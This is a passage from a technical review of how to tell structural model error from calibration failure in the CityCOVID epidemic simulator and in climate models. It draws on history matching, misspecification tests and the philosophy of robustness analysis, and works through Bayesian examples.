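| 5% | 788 to 1,212 | 1,230 to 1,770 | none |
| 6% | 766 to 1,234 | 1,191 to 1,809 | 1,191 to 1,234 |
| 10% | 665 to 1,335 | 1,026 to 1,974 | 1,026 to 1,335 |

The simulator has a structural error at a tolerance of 5 per cent but not at 6 per cent. Reporting the smallest tolerance that at least one parameter setting meets, about 5.3 per cent here, would be more informative and would let readers decide whether an error of that size matters.

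### An ocean current that was too strong

Williamson and colleagues applied the method to HadCM3, a UK Met Office climate model that simulated too strong an Antarctic Circumpolar Current, the eastward flow around Antarctica. Observations put the flow between South America and Antarctica at 134 ± 15 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second). Among models of HadCM3's generation, simulated flows ranged from −6 to 336 sverdrups, and only two models agreed with the observations. The excess in HadCM3 therefore looked like a structural error.

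The team varied 27 atmosphere and ocean parameters together in an ensemble that volunteers ran on their home computers. More than 3,500 of the 10,000 planned runs had completed 120 simulated years. An earlier history match had already discarded 56 per cent of the parameter space by comparing global temperature and rainfall with observations. For the current, the team set the discrepancy variance to zero to find out what HadCM3 could do, and treated the ±15 as three standard deviations. This comparison removed 90.4 per cent of the remaining space and left 4.3 per cent of the original.

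The remaining space contained completed runs with a realistic current, so the result did not depend on the surrogate alone. The team examined one of these runs in detail and found that it had better winds than the standard HadCM3 over much of the globe and better salinity almost everywhere outside the Arctic. However, it was too cold by more than 5 °C in the North Pacific and by up to 5 °C in part of the subtropical Atlantic. If these cold seas are a more serious fault than an overly strong current, the excess flow would still count as structural under Williamson's definition.

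To address this, the team added the temperature of the subtropical Atlantic to the comparison, with a tolerance of 2.5 °C (again treated as three standard deviations). This left 0.7 per cent of the original space. They had no computing time for another wave, so they did not run HadCM3 in that space to check the surrogate's predictions. They concluded that the strong current was "not a structural error, but a calibration error", but acknowledged that improving the current might still make ocean temperatures less accurate. Their evidence is strong for the current alone, but weaker when temperatures are included.

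The results also suggest why earlier tuning had failed. Climate modellers usually adjust one or two parameters at a time. Two of HadCM3's cloud parameters set how fast droplets turn into rain and how humid the air must be for clouds to form. According to the surrogate, if either is kept low, near its value in the standard model, no setting of the other 26 parameters is acceptable. A bias can therefore look structural when the cause is a single parameter fixed at the wrong value.

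### Forests that needed different settings

In 2016, McNeall and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the forests in FAMOUS. They could not reconcile its Amazon forest with its forests in Central Africa, South East Asia and North America. They used 100 runs that varied seven vegetation and land surface parameters. They compared each region's forest fraction with observations, assuming an observation error of 0.05 and, at first, no model discrepancy. At the default parameter values, the implausibility was 3.99 for the Amazon and below 1.3 for each of the other forests.

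About 12 per cent of the settings survived, though the default did not. McNeall and colleagues rejected the literal reading of this result, that FAMOUS has no structural error and needs new parameter values, for several reasons. The surviving settings were near the edges of the ranges, where the surrogate's predictions are least certain. Its best predictions there were compromises, with too little forest in the Amazon and too much elsewhere. Settings in a different part of the parameter space suited all three of the other forests, even though the North American forest is of a very different type from the tropical ones. When the team reduced the assumed error to 0.01, the settings that suited the Amazon hardly overlapped with those that suited the other forests.

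They then assumed that FAMOUS makes the Amazon's forest fraction 0.3 too low, give or take 0.03, and repeated the match. This time 57 per cent of the settings were not ruled out. They present this as a counterexample to Williamson and colleagues' suggestion that better searches would remove many apparent structural errors.

The second match is not independent evidence for that conclusion, because the team had allowed for an Amazon error of 0.3, exactly the error at the default setting. With that allowance, the Amazon comparison could no longer rule out the default. The first match was also sensitive to the tolerance. A gap of 0.3 and an implausibility of 3.99 imply a combined standard deviation of 0.075. Adding a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.07 would have lowered the implausibility to 2.9, and the default would have been accepted without assuming that the Amazon was too sparse.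 The separation between the preferred settings is better evidence of a conflict, but it does not show where the fault is.

### Giving the Amazon the right climate

The bias might arise because FAMOUS omits deep roots that reach water in dry periods, or because its Amazon climate is wrong. *Correcting a bias in a climate model with an augmented emulator* (McNeall, Williams and colleagues, 2020) used the same 100 runs to test the climate explanation. Temperature and rainfall varied between regions, and they also varied between runs because the ensemble included ten settings of the atmosphere and ocean.

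The researchers added local temperature and rainfall to the surrogate's seven inputs and trained it on all three tropical forests together, for a total of 300 examples. Its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for surrogates without the climate inputs. In FAMOUS, the Amazon is considerably too warm and slightly too dry. With the new surrogate, the researchers could replace the simulated climate with the observed one and predict how much forest FAMOUS would grow.

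The table shows the implausibility of the default parameters before and after this correction. The team assumed perfect observations and a discrepancy of only 0.01, so the Amazon's value before the correction is higher than in 2016.

| Forest | With simulated climate | With observed climate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.94 | 1.31 |
| South East Asia | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| Central Africa | 0.77 | 1.50 |

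The Amazon's shortfall in forest fraction fell from about 0.3 to 0.08. Of the settings that suited at least one tropical forest, the share that suited all three rose from 2.6 to 31 per cent. McNeall and colleagues concluded that the wrong climate was enough to explain the sparse Amazon, without a further structural error in the land surface.

That conclusion attributes most of the error to another part of FAMOUS, but it does not rule out some error in the vegetation rules. With the right climate, the simulated forest in Central Africa became less accurate, and the overlap between its acceptable settings and South East Asia's fell from 74 to 34 per cent. The team thinks this may indicate a missing process whose effect the parameters had partly hidden. The surrogate also assumes that all tropical forests respond to climate in the same way, and few runs were available near Central Africa's observed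 climate. Sparse forest reduces rainfall, so the vegetation error may have caused some of the Amazon's dryness rather than resulted from it.

The diagnosis changed for both climate models when researchers varied something that earlier work had held fixed. In HadCM3 they varied a large set of parameters, and in FAMOUS they varied the climate that the vegetation received. For the claim that CityCOVID has a model-form error, researchers have not yet run a similar test, in which they would vary the fixed hospital death probability.

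### What a history match of CityCOVID would need

Robertson and colleagues already have 35,000 runs and a surrogate, which is enough for a first wave of history matching. Chicago's epidemic happened only once, so the denominator of the implausibility measure would also have to include the variance between runs with different random seeds.

Suppose the comparison uses the total of about 2,000 deaths, which has a standard deviation of about 45 from chance alone. If the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 3 per cent, or 60 deaths, the combined standard deviation is 75. Every setting within three standard deviations of the record, or 225 deaths, would then survive the match, even with no allowance for discrepancy. With a perfect surrogate, the limit would be 135 deaths. Both calibrations had CRPS values for deaths well below these limits, so some settings would quite possibly survive,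 and the underprediction would then not count as a structural error by this standard.

If the match ruled out every setting, the modeller could repeat it with the hospital death probability allowed to vary within a range doctors consider realistic. If some settings were then no longer ruled out, a wrong fixed value for that probability would be enough to explain the conflict, although the adjusted value might instead be compensating for deaths outside hospital. If every setting was still ruled out, changing that probability alone could not resolve the conflict.

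### A formal test of misspecification

A statistical test can replace the chosen tolerance with a controlled rate of false alarms. The null hypothesis is that the data came from the simulator and its noise model at some parameter setting. One common check compares the data with new data simulated from the posterior, but it raises too few alarms if the posterior was fitted to the same data. Another approach is to compare the simulator with rival models, which must first be built.

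*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) generates rival models automatically by blending the model's predictions at different parameter values. Suppose the recorded death rate among hospital patients was 20 per cent in March and 10 per cent in May, each with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A model with one constant rate would fit best at 15 per cent, 2.5 standard deviations from each record. An equal blend of 10 and 20 per cent makes each record about 11 times more probable than the single rate does. If both recorded rates had been 15 per cent, the blend would have made each record 23 times less probable than the single rate would.

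The method compares two distributions over parameter values. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ that minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \log p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta) + \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0),$$

where $p_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability of observation $i$ at parameter value $\theta$, and the last term penalizes distance from the prior $Q_0$. The alternative, which Liu and colleagues call the predictively oriented posterior, minimizes

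$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \int p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta) + \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0).$$

The two expressions differ only in whether the logarithm is taken before or after the averaging. The first requires each parameter value to explain all the data by itself, while the second lets different values explain different observations. If the model is right, a blend of parameter values has no lasting advantage, and both distributions should narrow towards the true value as data accumulate. If the model is wrong, the ordinary posterior still narrows, but the alternative stays wide whenever a blend predicts better than any single value.

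Some difference between the two is normal in a finite dataset, so the test uses a parametric bootstrap to find out how much to expect:

1. Fit both distributions to the real data and measure the distance between their predictions, $T$.
2. Take the mean of the ordinary posterior as a stand-in for the true parameter value.
3. Simulate many artificial datasets from the model at that value. The model is correct for these data by construction.
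4. Fit both distributions to each artificial dataset and compute $T$ again.
5. Reject the model if the real $T$ is larger than, say, 95 per cent of the artificial ones.

Liu and colleagues tried this on three simple curves with one or two parameters. When the data came from a different curve, the real $T$ was far out in the tail of the artificial values. Faults were easier to detect with larger datasets but harder with many free parameters, probably because each free parameter adds to the compensation. A simulator with nine free parameters can therefore pass the test more easily than one with four.

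The theory behind the false alarm rate is incomplete. Liu and colleagues proved that, for models linear in their parameters, a small error in the stand-in value has only a small effect on the bootstrap. The proof does not cover normal priors. The guarantee of a correct false alarm rate also depends on how quickly the two sets of predictions converge, which is not yet well understood.

Computing time is another obstacle. Each artificial dataset needs two new fits, so 100 datasets would need 200, as many as the simulation-based calibration suggested earlier. CityCOVID is far too slow for this, but its surrogate may be fast enough. Robertson and colleagues used the standard form of the Stein method in 2025, and the new algorithm requires a one-line change to it. The modeller would first have to correct the noise model for the overlap between weekly averages, because that overlap alone could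 lead to a rejection even if CityCOVID were perfect.

For slow simulators, Liu and colleagues suggest skipping the bootstrap and comparing the two distributions by eye. They tried this on artificial data from seismic imaging, which uses the arrival times of waves to estimate how fast they travel through the ground. The model had 16 sensors, 256 arrival times and 441 unknown speeds. The two distributions were almost identical when the model used the right sensor positions, but differed clearly when it used wrong ones. With the wrong positions, the ordinary posterior was also too confident near the sensors.

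The wave equations were correct, but the sensor positions, which are an input, were wrong. A rejection therefore shows that the model as a whole does not fit, but not that the simulator's rules are wrong. Liu and colleagues leave locating the fault to future work. The test also cannot detect a fault whose effect another parameter value reproduces exactly, such as the three extra influenza patients a day in the earlier example.

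### What neural networks fail to detect

Neural posterior estimation trains a network on simulated data with known parameter values. Given real data, the network then returns a posterior almost at once. Because it is trained only on simulated data, it has no information about how reality differs from the simulator. In the study by Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues, a neural network estimated epidemics with almost no bias, but its test epidemics came from the same simulator as its training data.

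*Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Jang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested such networks on four problems in which the simulator was wrong. It compared the standard method with the paper's own method, SPIN, which learns to translate real observations into ones that look simulated while preserving information about the parameters. The table gives the coverage error, which is the difference between how often the posterior's intervals contain the true value and how often they should. Zero is ideal, and the worst possible values are 0.5 and −0.5.

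| Problem | What the simulator gets wrong | Standard network | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Ignores delays in weekend reporting | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pendulum | Ignores friction | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Wind tunnel | Simplifies the airflow | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Light tunnel | Simplifies the optics | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The standard network performed well despite the reporting delays, which are a mild fault. It was badly overconfident on the other three problems, and SPIN only partly corrected this in the two physical experiments.

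Simpler methods train the network so that real and simulated data look alike overall, but this can discard information about the parameters. On the pendulum, one such method reduced the typical error of the estimates from 0.77 to 0.51, but it made the posterior even more misleading about their accuracy. The average log probability density at the true values fell from −50 to −90, although the results varied widely between training runs.

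These methods all aim to improve parameter estimates when the simulator is faulty, but none tests whether it is faulty. Making real data resemble simulated data may even remove the misfit that a history match or formal test would detect. SPIN also needs a collection of real observations to learn this translation, but Chicago had only one first wave. Jang and colleagues could measure the remaining overconfidence only because they knew the true parameter values, which nobody knows for a real epidemic.

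## What agreement between calibration methods shows

Robertson and colleagues based their diagnosis of a model-form error in CityCOVID on neither a history match nor a formal test. They saw the same opposite biases in two calibrations and inferred that the simulator was at fault. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Two calibrations produce forecasts with the same bias.
2. The calibrations are independent of each other.
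3. If the bias came from a fault in one calibration, the other would be unlikely to repeat it.
4. The cause therefore lies in something that both calibrations share.
5. What they share is the structure of the simulator.

The last step is the weakest, but the earlier ones also need some qualification.

### The same direction, but perhaps not the same size

Both calibrations are biased in the same direction, but the scores Robertson and colleagues report are unsigned, so they don't show whether the biases are also similar in size. If one calibration underpredicted deaths by 10 per cent and the other by 2 per cent, most of the larger error would seem to come from something the calibrations do not share.

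But even if the whole error comes from the simulator, its size in each outcome depends on how the calibration weights the outcomes. In the earlier example, the shortfall in deaths ranged from 7 to 30 per cent depending on the weights, but the simulator always produced 10 deaths per 100 hospitalizations. Comparing the ratio of deaths to hospitalizations in the two CityCOVID ensembles would therefore be better. If both ratios fall equally far below Chicago's, a shared cause is much more likely than if only the signs of the errors agree.

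The signs of forecast errors can easily agree by chance. Two outcomes allow four combinations of too high and too low, so a faulty calibration would have a one in four chance of matching another if all four were equally likely. The chance is probably higher, because fitting a parameter that raises both outcomes tends to leave errors of opposite sign, which makes two of the combinations more likely and moves the chance of a match toward one in two.

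### How independent the calibrations were

Robertson and colleagues call the two calibrations "independent formulations of the estimation problem". They certainly differ in many ways.

| | First calibration (IMABC) | Second calibration (MCMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters | Nine | Four |
| Source of the outputs during fitting | CityCOVID itself | Random forest surrogate |
| Measure of fit | Distance from the data | Likelihood with normal noise |
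| Weight of each day | More for recent days | Equal |
| Size of the noise | Not estimated | Estimated with the parameters |

But they also have a lot in common:

- The records. Both calibrations used Chicago's bed and death series, so a mismatch between the records and what CityCOVID counts would affect both.
- The history behind the records. If Chicago had unusually many deaths by chance, both calibrations tried to fit the excess.
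- The simulator's rules, its artificial residents and their daily schedules.
- The fixed parameters, including the hospital death probability and the length of hospital stays.
- Averaging over seeds.
- Part of the search. Robertson and colleagues used the first calibration's runs to choose the four parameters for the second, and its results to choose their ranges.

The averaging may have differed in one detail. Ozik and colleagues describe computing an error for each run and averaging the errors, whereas Robertson and colleagues describe the same calibration as comparing averaged curves with the data. The two are not equivalent. If $f$ is the output of a single run, $y$ is the observation and the errors are squared, then

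$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big] = \big(y-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f).$$

Averaging the errors of individual runs penalizes settings whose runs vary widely, while comparing averaged curves ignores that variation. Neither method measures how probable a single history like Chicago's would be.

The shared search threatens independence more directly, because a mistake in the first calibration can carry over to the second. Suppose a simulator is perfect and the right value of its one parameter is 1,000 hospitalizations. A programming error makes the first calibration return 1,200. The modeller then searches from 1,100 to 1,300 with a second method, which works correctly and returns 1,100, the best value in that range. Both calibrations overpredict, and the modeller wrongly attributes the error to the simulator. A posterior concentrated at the lower limit would reveal the mistake, but a modeller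 who looked only at the forecasts would miss it.

Two calibrations of one simulator can never be independent in every respect, but Robertson and colleagues' argument only requires that a fault in one does not make a similar fault in the other more likely. Many of the differences in the table help meet this requirement. The first calibration used no surrogate, so surrogate error cannot be the only cause of the shared bias. The second weighted all days equally, so the first's extra weight on recent days cannot be the only cause either.

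The second calibration dropped five parameters, including infectivity in nursing home isolation. Raising this parameter would infect more frail residents and so increase deaths relative to hospitalizations. But the first calibration could adjust it and had the same bias, so dropping it probably didn't cause the shortfall in deaths.

### Two samplers of one posterior

Agreement is least informative when both methods sample the same posterior. The simulator or surrogate, the data, the likelihood and the prior together determine the posterior, so two correct samplers must return the same distribution, apart from random error. This holds whether the simulator is perfect or badly wrong, which means that agreement is evidence only that the sampling works.

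The 2025 comparison of MCMC with the Stein method is close to this case. To make the comparison fair, Robertson and colleagues gave both methods the same surrogate, training runs, data and parameter ranges. With both methods, the surrogate settings that fit the data showed a higher transmission rate going with a later start to the epidemic and with more people staying at home. Both would have produced this pattern even if the hospital rules in CityCOVID were wrong.

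A disagreement between samplers is more informative because it must have a cause. The Stein posterior was much broader than the MCMC posterior, which Robertson and colleagues attribute to the noise sizes they fixed in one method and estimated in the other. The two methods therefore targeted slightly different posteriors. They also warn that the Stein particles are not guaranteed to be samples from the intended posterior.

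Robertson and colleagues compared the results from smaller groups of particles with those from a much larger one, and chose 200 particles because adding more made little difference. This check compares the method with itself, so it can detect when there are too few particles but not a fault that is present at every group size.

The agreement between IMABC and MCMC is more informative because they used different measures of fit and therefore had different posteriors. They could have disagreed even if both had worked correctly.

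### From a shared cause to a faulty structure

If the two calibrations were unlikely to fail in the same way, the bias probably comes from something they share, although two unrelated faults could still match by coincidence. But the simulator's rules are only one of the six things listed above.

One could defend the last step by defining "model-form error" broadly enough to include wrong fixed parameters. The conclusion would then be more likely to be true but less useful, because it would no longer distinguish a wrong parameter value from a wrong rule. The broader definition would still leave out the records, the luck in Chicago's history and the shared search.

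Robertson and colleagues diagnose a hospital death rate that is too low in the simulator, a more specific claim than general model-form error. The simulator would also produce too few deaths per occupied bed if its patients stayed in hospital too long, or if it omitted real deaths that occur outside hospital. A second calibration with the same bias confirms the shortfall but doesn't distinguish between these causes.

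Biologists once had a similar problem with the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane that appeared in early electron micrographs of bacteria. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) cites the case from the philosopher Sylvia Culp's work. Mesosomes appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. More micrographs of samples prepared in the same way would only have produced more agreement, so researchers had to change the preparation to find the cause.

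### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' theorem shows how much agreement can achieve. Suppose one calibration gives a biased forecast, and the modeller considers three explanations:

- structural error, with a probability of 0.4
- a failure of the calibration method, also 0.4
- another shared cause, such as death records that include deaths the simulator does not count, with a probability of 0.2.

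The modeller then tries a second method. If the bias has a structural or otherwise shared cause, the second method will probably repeat it, say with probability 0.9. If the bias came from a failure of the first method, the second will repeat it only by coincidence, with probability 0.25 if all four combinations of signs are equally likely.

The second method does repeat the bias. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of this result gives 0.36, 0.10 and 0.18, which add up to 0.64. Dividing by 0.64 gives the new probabilities: 0.56 for structural error, 0.16 for method failure and 0.28 for the other shared cause. After $k$ further methods that all repeat the bias, the probability of structural error is

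$$P_k = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9^k}{0.4 \times 0.9^k + 0.4 \times 0.25^k + 0.2 \times 0.9^k} = \frac{0.4}{0.6 + 0.4\,(0.25/0.9)^k}.$$

| Further methods that agree | Structural error | Method failure | Another shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

Agreement quickly makes method failure improbable, but the probability of structural error never exceeds two thirds. The modeller initially considered structural error twice as probable as the other shared cause, and agreement does not change that ratio because it is equally likely under both. If the modeller had considered them equally probable, the limit would have been one half.

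The result also depends on how likely the second method is to match a faulty one by chance. If that probability is 0.5 instead of 0.25, agreement between the two methods raises the probability of structural error only to 0.49.

Agreement from a second sampler of the same posterior is even weaker evidence of structural error. Suppose the 0.4 probability of method failure consists of 0.1 for a sampling fault and 0.3 for faults in the surrogate, the likelihood or the parameter ranges. The new sampler would repeat the bias with probability 0.25 if the sampling was at fault, but 0.9 if the fault was in something it reuses. If it does repeat the bias, the probability of structural error rises from 0.40 to only 0.43.

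The table also assumes that each new method could avoid the fault independently of the others. If the 0.25 is instead the chance that all the methods share a weakness, such as parameter ranges copied from the first calibration, then either every method repeats the bias or none does. A second agreeing method still raises the probability of structural error to 0.56, but a third leaves it at 0.55, so the modeller learns nothing from the additional agreement.

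### Independent lies

Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis, and a result is robust if many different methods produce it. The population biologist Richard Levins gave the best-known account in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). All biological models simplify, so any result might come from a simplification instead of from biology. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the results are similar, they probably depend on the shared assumption.

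A standard example is the Volterra principle. In many different models of predators and their prey, a poison that kills both species leaves fewer predators but more prey. The models differ in details such as whether prey can hide, so no single one of those details seems to be responsible for the result.

Levins treated agreement between models as evidence for what they share, whereas Robertson and colleagues, in their argument about CityCOVID, use agreement to attribute error to what is shared. Both arguments require that the unshared parts fail independently and that we can identify which shared part is responsible.

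The philosopher William Wimsatt explained why independence matters. If each of $n$ methods misleads with probability $p$, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead is $p^n$. For three methods that each mislead 20 per cent of the time, this is 0.8 per cent. A possible shared fault changes the calculation. If there is a probability $c$ of a fault that misleads every method at once, the total becomes

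$$c + (1-c)\,p^n.$$

When $c$ is 5 per cent, the chance that all three methods mislead is still 5.8 per cent, and adding more methods cannot reduce it below 5 per cent.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins's account in 1993. They pointed out that his method requires the models to share a biological assumption, so the models are not independent. The models are not logically independent either, because they may contradict each other. For example, a model that assumes random mating and one that assumes mating between similar individuals can't both be true. They also warned that a robust result may reflect something the models have in common rather than a fact about the world.

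That warning is less damaging for the modeller of CityCOVID, who is looking for a fault and wants to find something the calibrations have in common. It still applies to the last step of the argument, though, because what they have in common may be the records or the search instead of the simulator.

Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) sets out conditions under which agreement between climate models would mean that a prediction is probably true, justify much more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. Parker concludes that scientists could not show that the models of the time met these conditions. Those models were developed from some of the same earlier models and share simplifications, just as two calibrations of CityCOVID share a simulator.

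Jacob Stegenga and Tarun Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), distinguished two kinds of independence. Methods can be independent because they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. They can also be independent in probability, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, knowing one method's result does not help us predict the other's. Stegenga and Menon showed that the first kind does not guarantee the second, and that two lines of evidence with different assumptions can even support a hypothesis less than one of them does alone. IMABC and MCMC are largely independent in the first sense because they are different algorithms with different measures of fit, but the inherited parameter ranges and shared records partly undermine their independence in probability.

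*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes the evidential value of robustness as contested and adds that a failure to find robustness can also be useful. Lehtinen argues that when different derivations of the same result provide empirical support, they do so by strengthening indirect links to the evidence, not by giving the result a high absolute probability. The ceiling of two thirds in the worked example is a simple case of real but limited support.

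### Ruling out rivals

Schupbach thinks philosophers have overemphasized independence. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen grains from one species of plant. He tried other species, which ruled out the unusual shape of those grains as the cause. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later researchers changed the fluid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin eventually used these experiments to argue that the motion comes from invisible movements within the fluid.

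Schupbach argues that these experiments were persuasive because each one changed the detail that a particular rival explanation depended on. By the usual standards of independence, however, they were poor evidence, because many were almost identical and shared most of their equipment. A fault in one would have been a good reason to distrust the others.

He therefore proposes a different criterion. Suppose a hypothesis $H$ and a rival $H'$ both explain the results so far. A new method is useful if $H$ would explain well why it gave the same result, while $H'$ would explain well why it gave a different one. If the method gives the same result, that counts against $H'$. The new method need not be very different from the old ones, as long as it differs in a way that separates the two hypotheses.

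Schupbach makes "explain well" precise with a measure that he developed with Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis $h$ to explain a result $e$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \text{not } e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \text{not } e)}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the hypothesis makes the result more expected, and a negative value means the hypothesis makes the absence of the result more expected.

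We can apply this to the worked example after two methods have agreed, when the probabilities are 0.56, 0.16 and 0.28. The third calibration could use another new method with either the same records or death records that include only the deaths the simulator counts. If mismatched records were the cause, the bias would probably disappear with the second set of records, so suppose it persists with probability 0.2. The other probabilities stay the same. The table shows how well each hypothesis explains a third biased forecast.

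| Hypothesis | New method, same records | New method, matched records |
|---|---|---|
| Structural error | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Method failure | −0.84 | −0.64 |
| Mismatched records | 0.39 | −0.72 |

A third biased forecast from the same records can't distinguish structural error from mismatched records, because both explain it equally well. Matched records help distinguish them, because the bias should persist if structural error caused it and disappear if mismatched records did. If the bias persists, the probability of structural error rises to 0.84, well above the ceiling of two thirds. If it disappears, that probability falls to 0.14, and mismatched records become the most likely explanation at 0.56.

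Schupbach's criterion is also hard to apply when the rivals are parts of a complicated simulator. The modeller must have thought of each rival and know what it predicts. Brown could replace pollen with stone, but changing one rule in CityCOVID may change many outputs. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account for agreement between models.

### The most informative next calibration

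The worked example suggests how to choose the next calibration of CityCOVID. If $S$ is structural error, $O$ is a rival and $R$ is the new result, then

$$\frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(O \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(R \mid O)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(O)}.$$

A calibration result can change the relative odds of two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The modeller should therefore list the remaining alternatives to structural error and look for a calibration in which they would lead to a different result than structural error would.

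| Possible cause of the shared bias | Evidence from the first two calibrations | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate error alone | Ruled out | None needed |
| Extra weight on recent days alone | Ruled out | None needed |
| Parameter ranges taken from the first fit | Still possible | Search much wider ranges |
| Luck in Chicago's record | Still possible | Compare Chicago with single runs |
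| Deaths outside hospital | Still possible | Fit to hospital deaths only |
| Wrong hospital death probability | Still possible | Let it vary within a realistic range |
| Wrong hospital rules | Still possible | Change the rules |

Another sampling algorithm would not test any of the remaining possible causes. New weights for beds and deaths would also add little, because the best fit for any positive weights is already on the Pareto front of trade-offs between the two errors. Ozik and colleagues estimated this front, as did Binois and colleagues later.

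The search in *Staying on Track* made two of the useful changes by including the seed and using much wider ranges. For protective behaviour, for example, it covered 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 0.407 to 0.492 in the 2024 calibration. *Staying on Track* fitted only three parameters because it fixed the time of the first infections.

The results suggest that these choices matter. The 52 closest matches from that search covered a wide region of the parameter space. A comparison method that modelled the average over seeds found only one match that close. Under a much looser criterion, the comparison method found 923 matches and the search found 698. The comparison method also used a fixed grid of settings, so averaging over seeds may not explain the whole difference.

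These runs don't yet show whether the bias persists, because the score adds up the errors without their signs. Calculating the signed errors for the 52 closest runs would require no new simulations. If deaths are too low and beds too high in nearly all of them, the narrow ranges of the 2024 calibration become a less likely cause. A lack of bias would be harder to interpret, because the search selected those runs for matching both outcomes. Ranking Chicago's ratio of deaths to hospital days among unselected runs, as suggested earlier, would avoid this problem.

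The next calibration should combine these changes with a third, fitting CityCOVID to hospital beds and hospital deaths, searching wide ranges and comparing Chicago with single runs, while keeping the hospital death probability fixed. If the bias persisted, the inherited ranges, luck and deaths outside hospital would all be less likely explanations. The main remaining explanations would be the fixed hospital parameters and the hospital rules. If the bias disappeared, the modeller could undo the changes one at a time to find out which had removed it.

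The modeller should let the hospital death probability vary only after the other calibration has tested the rival explanations it could compensate for. Robertson and colleagues suspect that hospital deaths are the problem, but an adjustable death probability could compensate for almost any of the causes in the table. The bias would probably disappear whether the original value was wrong, the records included deaths at home or Chicago was unlucky. All of these hypotheses give that result a similar probability, so the odds between them would hardly change.

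A group with a supercomputer can manage the computation. According to Binois and colleagues, a single CityCOVID run takes about ten minutes, so 3,000 runs would take 500 hours one after another, but far less when hundreds run at the same time.

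## Finding the faulty component and correcting the forecast

If CityCOVID still has opposite biases after a calibration that tests the rival explanations, the fault probably lies in its hospital rules or their fixed parameters. The modeller can find out which by letting one suspected rule or parameter vary, refitting the simulator, and comparing the result with records that the fit did not use. Identifying the fault also matters for correcting the forecast, because a correction that suits one fault can fail badly for another.

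### Freeing the hospital death probability

A patient's chance of dying in CityCOVID depends on age. A simple test is to multiply every age group's death probability by the same factor $m$, which the calibration can adjust between, say, 0.5 and 2. A separate factor for each age group would fit the deaths by age exactly and leave nothing to check. Patients who die and patients who recover both stop spreading the virus, so changing $m$ barely alters the epidemic. For a first look, Robertson and colleagues could therefore multiply the simulated deaths in their existing 35,000 runs by $m$ instead of running CityCOVID again.

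Freeing $m$ will probably remove the shortfall in deaths whatever its cause, so the modeller needs further checks, such as fitting only the 60 days to 30 April and forecasting the remaining 35. This fit should use wide parameter ranges, because the 2024 ranges came from comparisons with the whole record, including May.

Another check is the length of hospital stays. Suppose a ward admits $A$ patients a day, who stay $L$ days on average and die with probability $p$. If admissions are steady, the ward holds $B = AL$ patients and $D = Ap$ of them die each day, so

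$$\frac{D}{B} = \frac{p}{L}.$$

Beds and deaths together determine only this ratio. If 15 per cent of real patients die and the average stay is 10 days, there are 1.5 deaths a day per 100 occupied beds. A simulator with the right death probability but 15-day stays predicts only one. Freeing $m$ would correct the ratio by raising the death probability to 22.5 per cent, which hospital discharge records would show to be wrong.

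Deaths by age provide a third check. Suppose the simulator has 750 younger patients, of whom 5 per cent die, and 250 older patients, of whom 25 per cent die. It predicts 100 deaths, but the records show 150. Setting $m$ to 1.5 corrects the total, with 56 deaths among younger patients and 94 among older ones. If the original probabilities were right and the other 50 deaths were among older people in nursing homes, the records will show about 38 younger deaths and 112 older ones. The adjusted forecast will then be about 19 too high for the younger group and 19 too low for the older group.

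CityCOVID's handling of nursing home deaths is a serious candidate for the faulty component. *Modeling an Individual's Progression of COVID-19*, Argonne National Laboratory's chart of the simulator's disease states, labels states "pre-death" only in hospital or intensive care. This suggests that simulated people could not die at home or in a nursing home, whereas the Chicago death series includes such deaths. However, the chart dates from December 2020, so the version that researchers fitted to the first wave may have differed.

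The table shows the results to expect after freeing $m$ and fitting all recorded deaths.

| Cause of the shortfall | Fitted death probability | Held-out weeks | Deaths by age | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death probability too low | Agrees with hospital records | Unbiased | Correct | Correct |
| Simulated stays too long | Higher than hospital records | Beds empty too slowly | Correct | Too long |
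| Treatment improved during the spring | Agrees with early records only | Too many deaths | Roughly correct | Roughly correct |
| Records include deaths outside hospital | Higher than hospital records | Wrong if the share of such deaths changes | Too few among the oldest | Correct |

Only the top row suggests that the death probability is the sole fault. For the bottom row, the modeller should refit using only hospital deaths. If $m$ returns to about 1, the hospital rules are sound. The remaining fault is then either a data mismatch or a missing process, depending on the purpose of the forecast. A hospital manager needs only records that match the simulator, but a health department that wants to forecast all deaths needs a simulator in which people can die outside hospital.

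### Influence maps

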